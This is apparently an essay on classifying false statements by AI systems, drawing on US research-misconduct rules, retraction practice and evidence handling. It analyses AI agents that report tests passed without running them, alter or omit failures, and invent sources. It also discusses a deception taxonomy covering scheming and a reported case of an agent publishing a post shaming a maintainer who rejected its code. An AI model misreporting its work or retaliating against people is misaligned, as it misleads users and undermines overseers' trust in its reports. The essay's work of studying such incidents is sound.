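# Classifying false statements by AI systems: what incident reporting can take from research misconduct cases

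## Research misconduct and AI incident reports: the background

US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in research. AI incident reports describe harm or misbehaviour involving AI systems, including false statements. People in both fields often start with a statement that has turned out to be false and have to work out how it arose. Universities and government offices have worked on that question for decades and have developed procedures for it. People who keep records of AI incidents took it up recently and usually have much less evidence.

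The wording of a false statement does not show how it arose. Suppose a laboratory notebook gives a freezer's overnight temperature as −80 °C when the freezer was at −60 °C. The entry would look the same whether the assistant wrote down the usual figure without checking the display or read −60 and wrote −80. Similarly, an AI system that tests software might report that all tests passed when it never ran them, or when it ran them and received a list of three failures. A user who sees only the final message cannot tell which happened. To tell the cases apart, someone needs the freezer's stored readings, or a record of the commands the AI system issued and their results.

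In November 2026, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, held back a report on correcting the scientific literature because of faults in its own references. *האקדמיות בארה"ב* (בליזובסקי, 2026), an article on the Israeli science site Hayadan, reported that the magazine *Science* had found references that looked fabricated. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) gives a milder account, in which the publications were real and relevant but some authors' first names were wrong. The errors escaped notice because staff added references during revision, after the main round of checking, and nobody ran a final verification. The Academies also ran an AI-detection tool over the body of the report and the passages around the faulty references, and it flagged nothing. The source of the errors remains unclear, since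 a careless typist, a faulty citation program or a language model could each attach a wrong first name to a real paper. The Academies could correct the references without knowing which was responsible.

### Who decides a research case in the United States

*Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a rule issued by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), governs biomedical and behavioural research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. The funded institution, usually a university, hospital or research institute, has the primary duty to investigate. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), established within HHS in 1993, oversees the institution's work and can make its own findings. The current rule applies to allegations that institutions receive on or after January 1, 2026. Earlier allegations stay under the 2005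 version unless the institution and the accused researcher both choose the new one.

A case begins when someone reports possible misconduct to an official. In the assessment, the institution's research integrity officer uses readily accessible information to decide whether the allegation falls under the rule and is specific enough to lead to evidence. If so, the institution must secure the relevant records and open an inquiry, a first review that normally takes no more than 90 days. The inquiry determines whether a full investigation is warranted and cannot result in a finding of misconduct. If an investigation is warranted, it must begin within 30 days of that decision and normally last no more than 180 days. The institution examines all the relevant records and interviews the respondent (the person accused), the complainant and any available witnesses. It transcribes every interview and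 gives the respondent 30 days to comment on a draft report. A separate deciding official then determines in writing whether misconduct occurred and who committed it. If the respondent appeals within the institution, the file normally goes to ORI only after the appeal ends.

To find misconduct, an institution must show a significant departure from accepted practice and a culpable state of mind. It must prove both by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each is more likely true than not. The final report must name the individual responsible, the type of misconduct and the publications that need correction.

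ORI normally reviews the institution's work rather than repeating it. According to ORI's *Institutional Record Guidance* (2025), the office uses the institution's record to oversee the proceeding and to decide whether to close the case or pursue it. Staff check whether the institution was timely, fair and thorough enough to support its conclusions, and they can return the record for correction. If ORI proceeds, it may gather more material, run its own analyses and meet the respondent before it closes the case, settles it or makes a finding. HHS can then require a correction or retraction, impose supervision on a grant, bar the researcher from advisory roles or try to recover funds. The respondent has 30 days to contest the outcome before an administrative law judge. The judge considers only whether the findings and sanctions are reasonable and free of material error, and hears no new evidence.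 The ruling goes to the Assistant Secretary for Health as a recommendation.

Misconduct cases can therefore be decided at two levels, by the institution and by ORI. Under the 2024 HHS rule, the lack of an ORI finding does not overturn the institution's determination. Bloomberg Law's *Investigating Allegations of Research Fraud* describes it as a common misunderstanding that an institution's finding becomes final only once ORI has ratified it. A university may have found misconduct by a researcher who has no federal finding, so the absence of a federal finding does not prove honest error.

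However, outsiders often have little else to read. While a case is open, institutions may disclose the names of respondents, complainants and witnesses only to people who need to know them. ORI proposed giving itself the power to publish notices of institutional investigations that ended without a federal finding, but dropped the idea after many commenters objected, citing confidentiality and overreach. The public may therefore never see an institution's detailed explanation of a false result.

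### What a retraction is

Journals have a separate instrument, retraction, which withdraws a paper that readers can no longer rely on. A published retraction notice announces the withdrawal and may give the reason. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body whose guidelines many journals follow, describes retraction as "a mechanism for correcting the literature and alerting readers" to seriously flawed work. The publisher MDPI quotes that definition in *Amending the Scientific Record* and adds that retraction is not a method of punishing authors. The paper normally stays available with the notice attached, so that anyone who has cited it can find out what happened.

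An editor retracts a paper because its findings cannot be trusted. To decide that, the editor may only need to know that the data do not support the figures. Finding out whether an author invented the data, mislabelled a file or trusted a faulty instrument may require notebooks and interviews to which the journal has no access. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* concludes that editors should review a paper's integrity separately from the institution's misconduct investigation, which includes "assessment of intentionality and culpability". Editors and institutions should still share information, because each may have facts that the other lacks.

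Separation is also meant to save time. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's 2025 guidelines state that a pending institutional investigation should not delay a retraction. Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland researcher who has identified many problematic papers, welcomed the change but thought the wording on timing too vague, since a notice can take many months even after the decision. 文 (2026), in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, relays a report in *Nature* that papers are typically retracted about 2.4 years after publication. Nobody knows how much of that time passes after the journal learns of the problem, because journals seldom disclose when they learned of it. The National Academies now propose that journals resolve most cases within 25 weeks of an editor learning of a concern.

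When the evidence against a paper is credible but incomplete, COPE's guidance lets journals publish an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while the matter is unresolved. Retraction Watch reported that an editor may later clear the paper, correct it, retract it or state that the concerns could not be resolved, and that the warning may remain permanently. Journals can therefore publish doubts about a paper without saying what explains them.

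In practice, many readers take a retraction as a verdict on the author. In the slides *Improving the Correction and Retraction Process and Communication about It*, the communication scholar Jamieson (2025) cites *Science*, which attributes the problem to the use of one word for both error and misconduct. The slides also cite a 2018 count in which nearly 40% of retraction notices mentioned no misconduct. Some of those notices may have omitted misconduct that did occur, so the figure can't be taken as the share of honest errors, but it does show that the label alone is a poor guide to the cause. According to 文, Dorothy Bishop, a member of the Academies' committee, told *Nature* that authors should not connect retraction with the stigma of misconduct. Editors can help by giving reasons, but COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complained to Retraction Watch that some notices disclose little beyond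 the retraction itself.

### Language models, agents and the traces they leave

A language model is a program that continues text. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, the same question can yield different answers on different runs. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings that developers adjust in training, first by having the model predict the next token across a vast body of text, and then by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer. The same procedure produces both true and false sentences, and it has no separate step that checks whether a finished sentence is true.

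Hallucination is the common name for false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact, and it covers quite different events. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, opens with an example from Google's AI Overview, which writes summaries above search results. It presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The summary agreed with its source, which was a joke. Shao also describes Whisper, OpenAI's speech-transcription system, which put misleading invented content into transcripts of medical conversations. Those transcripts departed from the recordings they were supposed to reproduce. In both cases, a reader with only the summary or the transcript would see a false statement presented as fact.

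Shao argues that hallucinations differ in kind from human misinformation because AI systems lack intent and any awareness of whether they are accurate. This reasonably describes many invented references, but it is too hasty as a general rule, at least for sorting incidents. A model that works by predicting tokens may still have had the correct information in its input, or its internal calculations may have distinguished the true answer from the false one. These are empirical questions, and the answers may vary by case. Shao's account of the causes of hallucinations suggests why outsiders struggle to answer them: gaps in the training data and failures of filtering sometimes show up in prompts and outputs, but the training process stays largely opaque.

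An AI agent is a language model that software has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. The model writes a command, the software executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Besides its answer, the agent leaves a tool log, which records these commands and results. In the software-testing example, the log would either contain no test command or show that a list of three failures came back before the agent reported success.

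Many models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, while working towards an answer. The trace might mention the three failures, which would be strong evidence for an investigator, or it might omit them. It is itself model output and may not reflect what actually produced the answer. Even a clear log shows only what the agent received, and a result can be present in a long input without affecting the final message. An investigator therefore needs further evidence before calling the report a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement that a model asserts although the evidence shows that it represents the statement as false.

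### Judging a person and classifying an event

An AI incident database is a public or official collection of reports of harm or misbehaviour involving AI systems, kept so that others can learn from what went wrong. A developer can check whether a failure has happened elsewhere, and a regulator or researcher can see which kinds recur. The cause of a failure matters because different causes need different remedies. Better source selection might have prevented the story about the bees, but it would not stop an agent that receives a correct result from reporting the opposite.

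The analogy fails mainly because research misconduct proceedings have a different purpose and are directed at a person. HHS defines the respondent as an individual, whom the institution must interview and who may comment, appeal and bring a lawyer. In setting sanctions, ORI considers whether the respondent showed remorse, cooperated or blamed others. None of this carries over to an AI model. Anyone can question a model about its earlier answer, but the reply is one more output from the same procedure and lacks the standing of testimony. A model has no career to protect and cannot be reprimanded, though companies and users may bear responsibility for what it did. If a researcher puts a model's inventions into a paper, the respondent is still the researcher. ORI released guidance for institutions on proceedings that involve generative AI on August 14, 2026.

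The comparison between the two fields therefore covers evidence and categories, not blame. An incident database might borrow the practices of securing records early, separating a false result from its explanation, and stating a standard of proof for each label. A database entry resembles a retraction more than a misconduct finding, because an entry, like a retraction, can record that a statement is unreliable while the cause is still undetermined.

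Rerunning the model can also partly substitute for the missing interview. If the developer has kept the same version of the model and the original input, an investigator can run the model many times, change one detail and observe whether the false statement returns. Research offices have no equivalent, because they cannot repeatedly return a researcher to the same situation with the same knowledge and temptations.

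## What counts as fabrication or falsification

An investigator has to establish how a research record is false before asking what the person intended, which is a separate element of the case. HHS defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification covers tampering with research materials, equipment or processes, and altering or leaving out data or results, so that the record misrepresents the research. In the freezer example, the assistant who never checked the display made up a reading, and the one who read −60 and wrote −80 altered a reading. Deleting two warm nights from a correct log also fits the definition of falsification, even though every remaining figure is right.

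### Data, results and accepted practice

Both definitions cover only data or results, so they exclude an exaggerated claim of novelty in a paper's introduction, even though it may mislead readers. HHS describes the research record as the record of data or results that embody the facts found by scientific inquiry, on paper or in electronic form. After public comment, it changed the wording to exclude purely internal presentations, where colleagues might catch and correct a problem before anyone reports it outside, though reports of laboratory meetings may still count as part of the record.

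Institutions judge whether conduct is a significant departure by comparing it with the accepted practices of the relevant research community. HHS draws those practices from its own rule, the policies of the Public Health Service agencies that fund research, and the professional codes and norms common among the researchers and institutions that apply for and receive their awards. Statisticians, for example, often replace missing values with estimates, which readers accept when the paper explains it, but presenting those estimates as measurements would be making up data.

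Funders' policies help set the baseline for accepted practice, so that baseline can change while the definitions stay the same. When ORI announced its guidance on generative AI in August 2026, it said that funding agencies are still developing their AI policies, which may inform accepted practice in some fields. According to *Generative AI in Research*, the University of Arizona's summary of the guidance for its researchers, generating or processing data with AI without disclosing it may be evidence of fabrication or falsification. Disclosure helps a researcher's defence, but a disclosed use can still depart from accepted practice. The university also passes on a warning that some smartphone cameras alter images automatically, so a tool can change data without the researcher noticing.

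### Is an invented reference fabricated data?

Language models often cite papers that do not exist. These references are plainly made up, but they usually aren't data, so they are a good test of the limits of the definition of fabrication.

Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, argue that references are sometimes data, so inventing them can be fabrication. The two research ethicists previously thought that invented citations fell outside misconduct. The federal misconduct rules do not define data, so Resnik and Hosseini borrow a definition from the Office of Management and Budget, under which research data are the recorded facts that scientists accept as "necessary to validate research findings". Most references fail that test, because they give credit, supply background or justify a method.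 But in a review article, or in a bibliometric study that measures patterns in the literature, the references are the material under study. Resnik and Hosseini imagine a review of 100 articles on a drug's side effects in which five articles mention a certain reaction, and none of the five exists. They would call this fabrication, and provable misconduct if the researcher was at least reckless.

They would not call the AI tool's made-up citation falsification, because the tool did not change an existing one. They also class wrong details in real references, and citing real papers for claims the papers do not support, as poor scholarship rather than misconduct. That seems too lenient for reviews. If the data of a systematic review are what reviewers extract from papers, then attributing a result to a real paper that reported the opposite changes the data. That looks like falsification, by the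 same reasoning that makes the five nonexistent articles fabrication.

One objection is that this stretches a definition written for laboratory data. Resnik and Hosseini concede that the officials who drafted the federal definition more than two decades ago probably weren't thinking of AI-generated citations, but reply that they are applying its existing rationale to a new situation. Their reply works well for systematic reviews, since nobody could check the count of side effects without the five articles. It is less convincing in other cases. A European Union definition that they cite as similar expressly excludes scientific publications from research data. An ordinary experimental paper might also take a crucial drug dose from a source that does not exist, so that its conclusion depends on the reference even though its own measurements are genuine.

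ORI's guidance is close to Resnik and Hosseini's position. According to the University of Arizona, an invented reference may not meet the definition of fabricated data, but where references are themselves data, as in a literature review, it can be the subject of a misconduct allegation. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Ankura, gives the same reading and bases it on the words "data or results". Neither account treats an invented reference in a review as misconduct by itself, because the institution must still prove the other elements of misconduct.

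In May 2026, three months before the guidance appeared, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave a broader description in a post written jointly with ORI staff. The post listed presenting nonexistent, AI-generated references as real among the acts that "could constitute data fabrication", and did not limit this to reviews. The word "could" allows for ORI's condition, so the two positions are compatible, but a researcher who read only the May post would expect a wider rule. The August guidance is the better indication of how ORI would treat a case because it is more recent and interprets the regulation directly.

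The National Science Foundation (NSF) uses the same "data or results" wording in its regulation, as the text on CustomsMobile shows. Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI* reproduces a change that took effect in December 2025. NSF's definition now covers misconduct that a person commits through other people, entities or tools, including AI-based ones, so a researcher can't answer an allegation by saying that software produced the false data. The change does not settle whether a reference counts as data. MeriTalk's *NSF Issues Guidance for Use of GenAI in Proposal Process* reports that NSF had already told applicants they are responsible for the accuracy and authenticity of AI-assisted content. An invented reference in a proposal can therefore cause trouble with NSF even if it is not fabrication.

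### How many there are

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited biomedical papers for invented references and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team took 2.5 million papers dated January 2023 to February 2026, with 126 million structured references, from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. For each reference it could verify, an automated system retrieved the record that the reference's identifier pointed to and compared it with the details in the citing paper. Mismatches went through filters meant to remove false alarms, then a search of PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classed a reference as fabricated if no database contained the work, and as a reference error if the work existed but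 the identifier belonged to something else.

Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that 4,046 of 97.1 million checked references matched no publication. These invented references appeared in 2,810 papers, 2,564 of which had only one or two. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, and ORI's guidance leaves the most room for a charge of fabrication in reviews. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references did not exist, though each of the 18 fitted the topic and named real urologists.

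These counts are probably too low, even though correcting for false positives would remove some 360 references from the total. The system's precision was 91%, so about nine in every hundred references it labelled as fabricated were not. But as Practical Neurology points out, the team did not estimate recall, the share of invented references that the system caught, and it excluded references without PubMed identifiers. About 29 million of the structured references went unverified. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the excluded references may well include a higher proportion of inventions than those the team checked. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter also gave too little detail about its AI-assisted method for readers to judge it.

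"Fabricated" means something different in the audit than in the HHS rule. Topaz's team applied it to any reference whose claimed title matches no existing work, whether it supports a central finding or a passing remark. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Hosseini called the audit "simplistic" because it did not separate references that function as data from the rest. The audit also could not establish causes. The sharp rise from mid-2024 fits the spread of language models, allowing for the months between submission and publication. But the team noted that paper mills, which sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, and changes in what the archive indexes may have contributed. Topaz thought many of the papers with one or two invented references contained honest mistakes by authors who had not checked an AI tool's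 output.

Editors still have to decide what to do with papers that contain invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary on the audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Resnik and Topaz would retract a paper only if the references matter to its results. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, said that PLOS does not automatically classify invented references as misconduct, because a misconduct finding involves intent and is for institutions to make. Topaz's team wants research-integrity databases to give fabricated references their own category, which would let databases record the problem before anyone knows its cause.

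### Do the words imply a state of mind?

So far this section has considered possible fabrication by researchers. In *ChatGPT*, an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia*, the journal's editor, Emsley (2023), applied the terms "fabrication" and "falsification" to the chatbot's output. He was planning a study of brain changes associated with antipsychotic drugs. ChatGPT suggested looking at the thalamus and, on request, supplied five supporting references. One was a real study that did not focus on the thalamus. He could not trace three of the other four, and their identifiers led to unrelated publications. When he told ChatGPT to check an incorrect reference, it apologized and gave a "correct" one that was also wrong, and a third attempt failed too. It also misreported the content of genuine papers that he knew, including his own.

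Emsley argued that hallucinations are false perceptions, whereas a chatbot that supplies a nonexistent paper has not misperceived anything. He cited ORI's definitions and concluded that he had encountered fabrications and falsifications. This goes too far as a legal reading, because a reference in a chat is not ordinarily data in a research record, but it is useful as a description of form. A nonexistent paper and a misreported real paper are different defects, and "hallucination" covers both. The distinction between them matters in practice, as one of the studies he cited shows. Of 115 references that ChatGPT generated for medical articles, 47% were invented, 46% were real but inaccurate, and only 7% were real and accurate.

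One objection to applying these terms to AI systems is that people fabricate and falsify things on purpose. Emsley partly accepts this, adding that "confabulations" would be a better word if one assumes no malicious intent. But Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, count both hallucination and confabulation among the "mental metaphors" borrowed from discussions of the human mind. Three Glasgow philosophers prefer "bullshit", according to Dolan (2024) in *Scholars*, but that word has a similar problem because in philosophy it usually means speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo proposed labels for particular errors, such as "non sequitur", according to Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. Those labels describe how an answer fails to follow from its input or training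 data, which is closer to what an outsider can check.

The HHS rule offers some support for using Emsley's words without implying intent. It defines fabrication and falsification separately from its requirement that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. If fabrication were deliberate by definition, that requirement would add nothing to a fabrication case. Other writers already use the words this way. *The need for prospective integrity standards for the use of generative AI* warns that "unintentional" fabrication and falsification by researchers may become more common, and *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* uses "fabrication" for nonexistent sources or data without attributing deceptive intent to the model.

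Members of the public who read that a model "falsified" its results will probably take it as an accusation. "Invented" and "altered" are safer terms for an incident record, provided that the record defines them by comparison with something outside the model. A statement is invented if what it describes does not exist or did not happen, and altered if it differs from a result the model received.

### Sorting a model's falsehoods by form

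Five forms cover most of what an incident report is likely to contain. The examples in the table concern an AI agent that tests software.

| Form | Example | Nearest research term |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or source | The agent cites a bug report that does not exist | Usually none; fabrication if sources are the data |
| Invented tool result or action | The agent reports that all tests passed but never ran them | Fabrication |
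| Altered result | Three tests failed and the agent reports one failure | Falsification |
| Omission | The agent lists the tests that passed and leaves out the three failures | Falsification, if the omission misrepresents the work |
| True statement that misleads | All tests passed, but they cover almost none of the new code | Questionable research practice |

A questionable research practice is careless or slanted conduct that falls short of misconduct, such as trying many analyses and reporting only the one that gave a striking result. This example is close to misconduct, because leaving out the other analyses can amount to omitting results.

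*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed scheme. It defines deception as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. This definition does not require the model to have intentions. The paper classifies deception in a matrix whose columns are three mechanisms: fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, which means misleading through the framing or emphasis of true statements. The rows are what the model misrepresents. Five apply to any model: facts about the world, its own confidence, its reasoning, its sources and its capabilities. Two more, future commitments and stated objectives, apply only where there is evidence that the model pursues a goal. Each cell in the first five rows separates misleading output that is a side effect of training from output the model selected to advance an objective. In the paper's example,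 a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety might lack accurate information, be following the user's apparent belief, or be serving an objective of its own.

Shi and colleagues built the matrix from existing research literature, not from incident reports. They drew the rows from a survey of what benchmarks (standard tests for models) and other studies measure, and the columns from philosophical work on human deception. Of the 50 benchmarks they then coded, all tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and only three touched on pragmatic distortion. A scheme built this way reflects the interests of the people who design tests, and they do not claim that it is complete.

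The matrix has two gaps that matter for sorting incidents. First, it has no row for invented tool results or actions. A false claim to have run a test fits awkwardly under capabilities, which concern what a model can do, or under reasoning, which concerns how it reached an answer. Second, the matrix puts both invented and altered content under fabrication. For an agent, this hides the difference between inventing a test and misreporting a real one. The grouping may be harmless for general knowledge questions, where there is often no particular result to compare with the answer.

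### Reports of the model's own work

A model's false report of its own work is the closest counterpart to a falsified research record. A research record describes what someone did and found, and readers who were not in the laboratory depend on it. An agent's statement that it ran the tests and all of them passed serves the same purpose. The test output is data, and the agent's report can be checked against the original in the tool log, just as the notebook can be checked against the freezer's stored readings. A wrong date for a historical event is also false, but it is a claim about the world that anyone can look up, and it isn't presented as a record of anything the model did.

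An invented reference can be either an invented source or an invented result, depending on the task. If a user asks a chatbot for an essay and it cites a nonexistent paper to support a background claim, the paper is an invented source. If the user asks an agent to search a database and list every trial of a drug, the list is the result of the work, and a nonexistent trial in it is an invented result. The distinction follows ORI's, which separates ordinary references from those in a literature review. Emsley's exchange is a borderline case. He told ChatGPT to check a reference, and if he could reasonably take the reply to mean that it had done so, the reply misreported what ChatGPT had done as well as naming a false source.

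HHS's treatment of internal presentations is also worth borrowing. Halfway through a task, an agent may write that the tests pass, then run them again, find a failure and report it correctly at the end. The early note was false, but the user received an accurate report. Counting every such note as an incident would penalise agents for correcting their errors. But if a person or another agent acted on the note before it was corrected, it had already served as a report.

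Finding a counterpart for accepted practice is harder. Shi and colleagues observe that omission is difficult to test because someone has to specify what the model should have said. Researchers can often rely on the norms of their field for this, but an agent's report may have little to be judged against except the user's instructions. If the user asked for every failure, they can show that one is missing. They have a weaker complaint about missing detail if they asked for a one-line status, unless that line says everything passed.

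## Keeping the evidence: research records and model logs

An investigator can check a report against the original record only if someone has kept that record and can show it is unaltered. Research institutions are legally required to collect and protect such records, but anyone investigating a model's false statement usually depends on what the user saved and what the developer agrees to disclose.

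### How institutions secure research records

ORI's *Research Records* (2025) lists material that may belong to the research record, including grant proposals, raw and processed data, laboratory notebooks, clinical records, theses, manuscripts, online content and journal articles. The list covers original observations and later documents that may misstate them. In the freezer example, it would include the stored readings, the notebook and any paper that reported −80 °C.

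Once an official decides that an allegation warrants an inquiry, the institution must promptly obtain the records and other evidence it needs, inventory them and store them securely. This step, called sequestration in the rule, can extend to forensic copies of hard drives, graphing software, and the orders and results of outside laboratories. Whenever possible, the institution must take the material before or when it notifies the respondent, and it must collect more whenever further items become relevant. Early collection leaves researchers less opportunity to alter the files and helps protect them from false suspicion of having done so.

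If the evidence sits on a microscope or sequencer that several laboratories share, the institution may copy the data, provided that the copy is "substantially equivalent in evidentiary value". ORI expects copied files to keep their folder structure and metadata, such as the time an instrument created a file. It also expects the raw data files themselves, "not just a screenshot or other replica". Ideally, a reviewer can trace a questioned figure step by step back to the source data. The institution also documents the chain of custody, meaning who is responsible for the records and where they are. COGR's *Research Integrity* page offers templates for custody logs, receipts and inventories.

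The institution then assembles the file that ORI will review. ORI's *Institutional Records* (2025) divides it into three parts:

- the records that the institution compiled or generated and then considered or relied on, including reports, research records, interview transcripts, the written decision and any appeal, but not draft reports
- a single index of the research records and evidence, leaving out anything the institution did not consider or rely on
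- a general description of what the institution sequestered but did not consider or rely on

The general description lets ORI see what material the institution did not use. If a committee never opened a hard drive, ORI can still see that the drive exists and demand it. The institution must keep all the sequestered evidence, used or not, for seven years after the institutional or federal proceeding ends, whichever is later, unless HHS takes custody or ORI advises otherwise.

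### When missing records count as evidence

Sometimes the records no longer exist, or the respondent won't hand them over. Section 93.105 of the rule, which ORI's *State of Mind* (2026) reproduces, treats a gap in the records documenting the questioned research as evidence of misconduct under either of two conditions:

- **Destruction:** HHS or the institution shows, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the accused researcher "intentionally or knowingly destroyed records after being informed of the research misconduct allegations".
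- **Failure to provide:** the respondent "claims to possess the records but refuses to provide them upon request".

These narrow conditions exclude researchers who threw out old notebooks before anyone complained, wiped a disk by accident, or say the data are lost. Even when a condition is met, the missing records are only one piece of evidence, and the institution still has the burden of proving misconduct.

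A notebook can be missing for many innocent reasons, but destroying it after learning of an allegation, or admitting to having it and refusing to produce it, suggests that the researcher expects the contents to be damaging. So a researcher who never saved the raw data is safer under the rule than one who saved the data and refuses to share them, even though this may seem to favour people who keep poor records.

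### What forensic checks can prove

Without the raw data, an investigator can still test whether the published figures are possible. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised a simple check called GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people answered a question with whole numbers from 1 to 7, and that their average answer was 5.19. The 28 answers must add up to a whole number. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146:

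- 145 ÷ 28 = 5.179, which rounds to 5.18
- 146 ÷ 28 = 5.214, which rounds to 5.21

No total produces 5.19, so the paper contains an error. The arithmetic does not show how the error arose. Someone may have mistyped 5.18 as 5.19, or made the number up. If one person skipped the question, the average could be right and the stated number of answers wrong, because 27 answers totalling 140 average 5.19.

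A figure that passes the test may still be false. With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimal digits can occur, so digits invented at random would pass 28% of the time. With 100 or more answers, every two-decimal average is possible, so the test can't detect false figures.

Image checks can also reveal an error without showing whether it was deliberate. If a paper's photographs of treated and untreated cells match down to the random speckle, at least one label is wrong. The author may have put the wrong file into the figure or reused a convenient picture on purpose. Rotation or retouching makes a simple mix-up less likely, and ORI lists image manipulation among the "affirmative acts" that can support a finding of intent. The source file's metadata can show which sample the microscope recorded and when. According to ORI, a discrepancy between the source file and the final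 illustration may indicate fabrication or falsification.

Software that estimates whether AI wrote a passage proves even less. ORI's guidance on generative AI covers proof of misconduct "beyond the use of AI detectors alone". A detector could correctly identify a results section as written by a model even if every result in it was genuine.

### The records a model leaves

Seven items document a model's statement roughly as notebooks and instrument files document a research result. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company or user places before the conversation, often where the reader cannot see them.

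| Item | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | What the user asked and supplied, and what the model answered | Whether hidden instructions shaped the answer |
| System prompt | Whether someone told the model to make the statement or withhold something | Why a model departed from its instructions |
| Tool log | Which commands ran and what results came back | Whether a result influenced the final message |
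| Model version | Which model an investigator should test | Why that model gave this answer |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness the software allowed in choosing tokens | Whether the answer was typical or a rare draw |
| Reasoning trace | Whether the model wrote down the correct information before giving a false answer | Whether the trace reflects what produced the answer |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the falsehood was already in a source the model received | Whether the model would have made the same claim without it |

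The most useful record depends on the false statement. For Google's summary of the joke about computer-powering bees, the retrieved document provides most of the evidence needed. For an agent that says all tests passed, the tool log is the most important record. The log has to come from the software that ran the commands, since the agent's own summary of them would also need checking. It should also be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

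*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of AI transcripts that people posted on X, includes a case where a system prompt was useful evidence. An AI agent proposed a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python library. After the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him. Readers could reasonably suspect that the agent's owner had told it to retaliate. The owner then released the system prompt, which was not explicitly designed to trigger that behaviour. This makes deliberate instruction less likely, though a prompt published afterwards is stronger evidence if it matches the one logged at the time.

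The research rule on missing records does not apply well to AI systems. It works because the person under suspicion is the one who destroys or withholds the records. A model's logs usually belong to a company or user, who may delete them to save storage or protect privacy, or withhold them to guard trade secrets. Refusing to share logs may reflect badly on the company, but it is hardly evidence that the model represented its statement as false. An incident record should therefore state which items are missing and who held them, without counting the gap as evidence of a knowing falsehood. If an agent deleted its own log, the deletion is a further event to investigate.

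### Why a later run may differ

When the records are incomplete, an investigator may try to reproduce the event by giving the model the same task again. Random sampling is one obstacle. If an agent falsely reports success in 2% of runs, there is about a 67% chance that 20 new runs will include no false report. It would take roughly 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Making the software always pick the most probable token removes the randomness but may not reproduce the failure, because the user may have received a less probable answer.

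The system may also have changed. A developer can replace the model behind a product name, or revise its system prompt, without telling users. A new run then tests a different system, and a correct answer may only mean that the developer has fixed the fault. An agent's surroundings can change too. A colleague may have repaired the failing code, or a website may have removed the page that caused the error.

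If the user or the service has deleted the conversation, the investigator has to reconstruct the prompt from memory, and a small difference in wording can change the answer. A successful reproduction shows that the model can produce the falsehood under the conditions of the new run, but it can't confirm that the original exchange happened as the user described.

### Share links and screenshots

Outsiders often start with something a user posted online. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected screenshots and public share links, which open a copy of a conversation on the chatbot provider's own site. They write that share links "cannot be doctored or faked", but they describe no test of this in their account of the method. The claim is plausible for the wording of the model's replies, because the page comes from the provider's server and the person who posts the link cannot simply retype a reply.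 This holds only if the web address is genuine and the service does not let users edit replies before sharing them.

A genuine shared page can still mislead, because a user may ask for an answer 20 times and share the strangest one. The page may also omit the model version, the tool log, and instructions saved in the user's settings that may have influenced the reply. Share links can disappear, so an investigator should save a dated copy straight away.

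Screenshots are weaker evidence than links to whole conversations. Anyone can use a browser's built-in tools to change the words on a page before taking a screenshot. Cropping can also hide an earlier message, visible through a link, in which the user told the model to play a liar. But as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out, screenshots can capture agents that work outside a chatbot, and the people who post them often explain the context.

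To limit fakes, the team had a language model mark down jokes, memes, scams and promotional posts and judge whether the evidence was plausible. On 52 test posts, its scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This agreement does not show that the posts were authentic, because the experts and the model judged the same posts and a careful forger would produce a plausible screenshot. The team accepts that some fakes may remain and suggests contacting the people who posted the reports. Investigators who do so should ask for the original session or log, for the same reason that ORI wants source files.

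### Who can reach the developers' records

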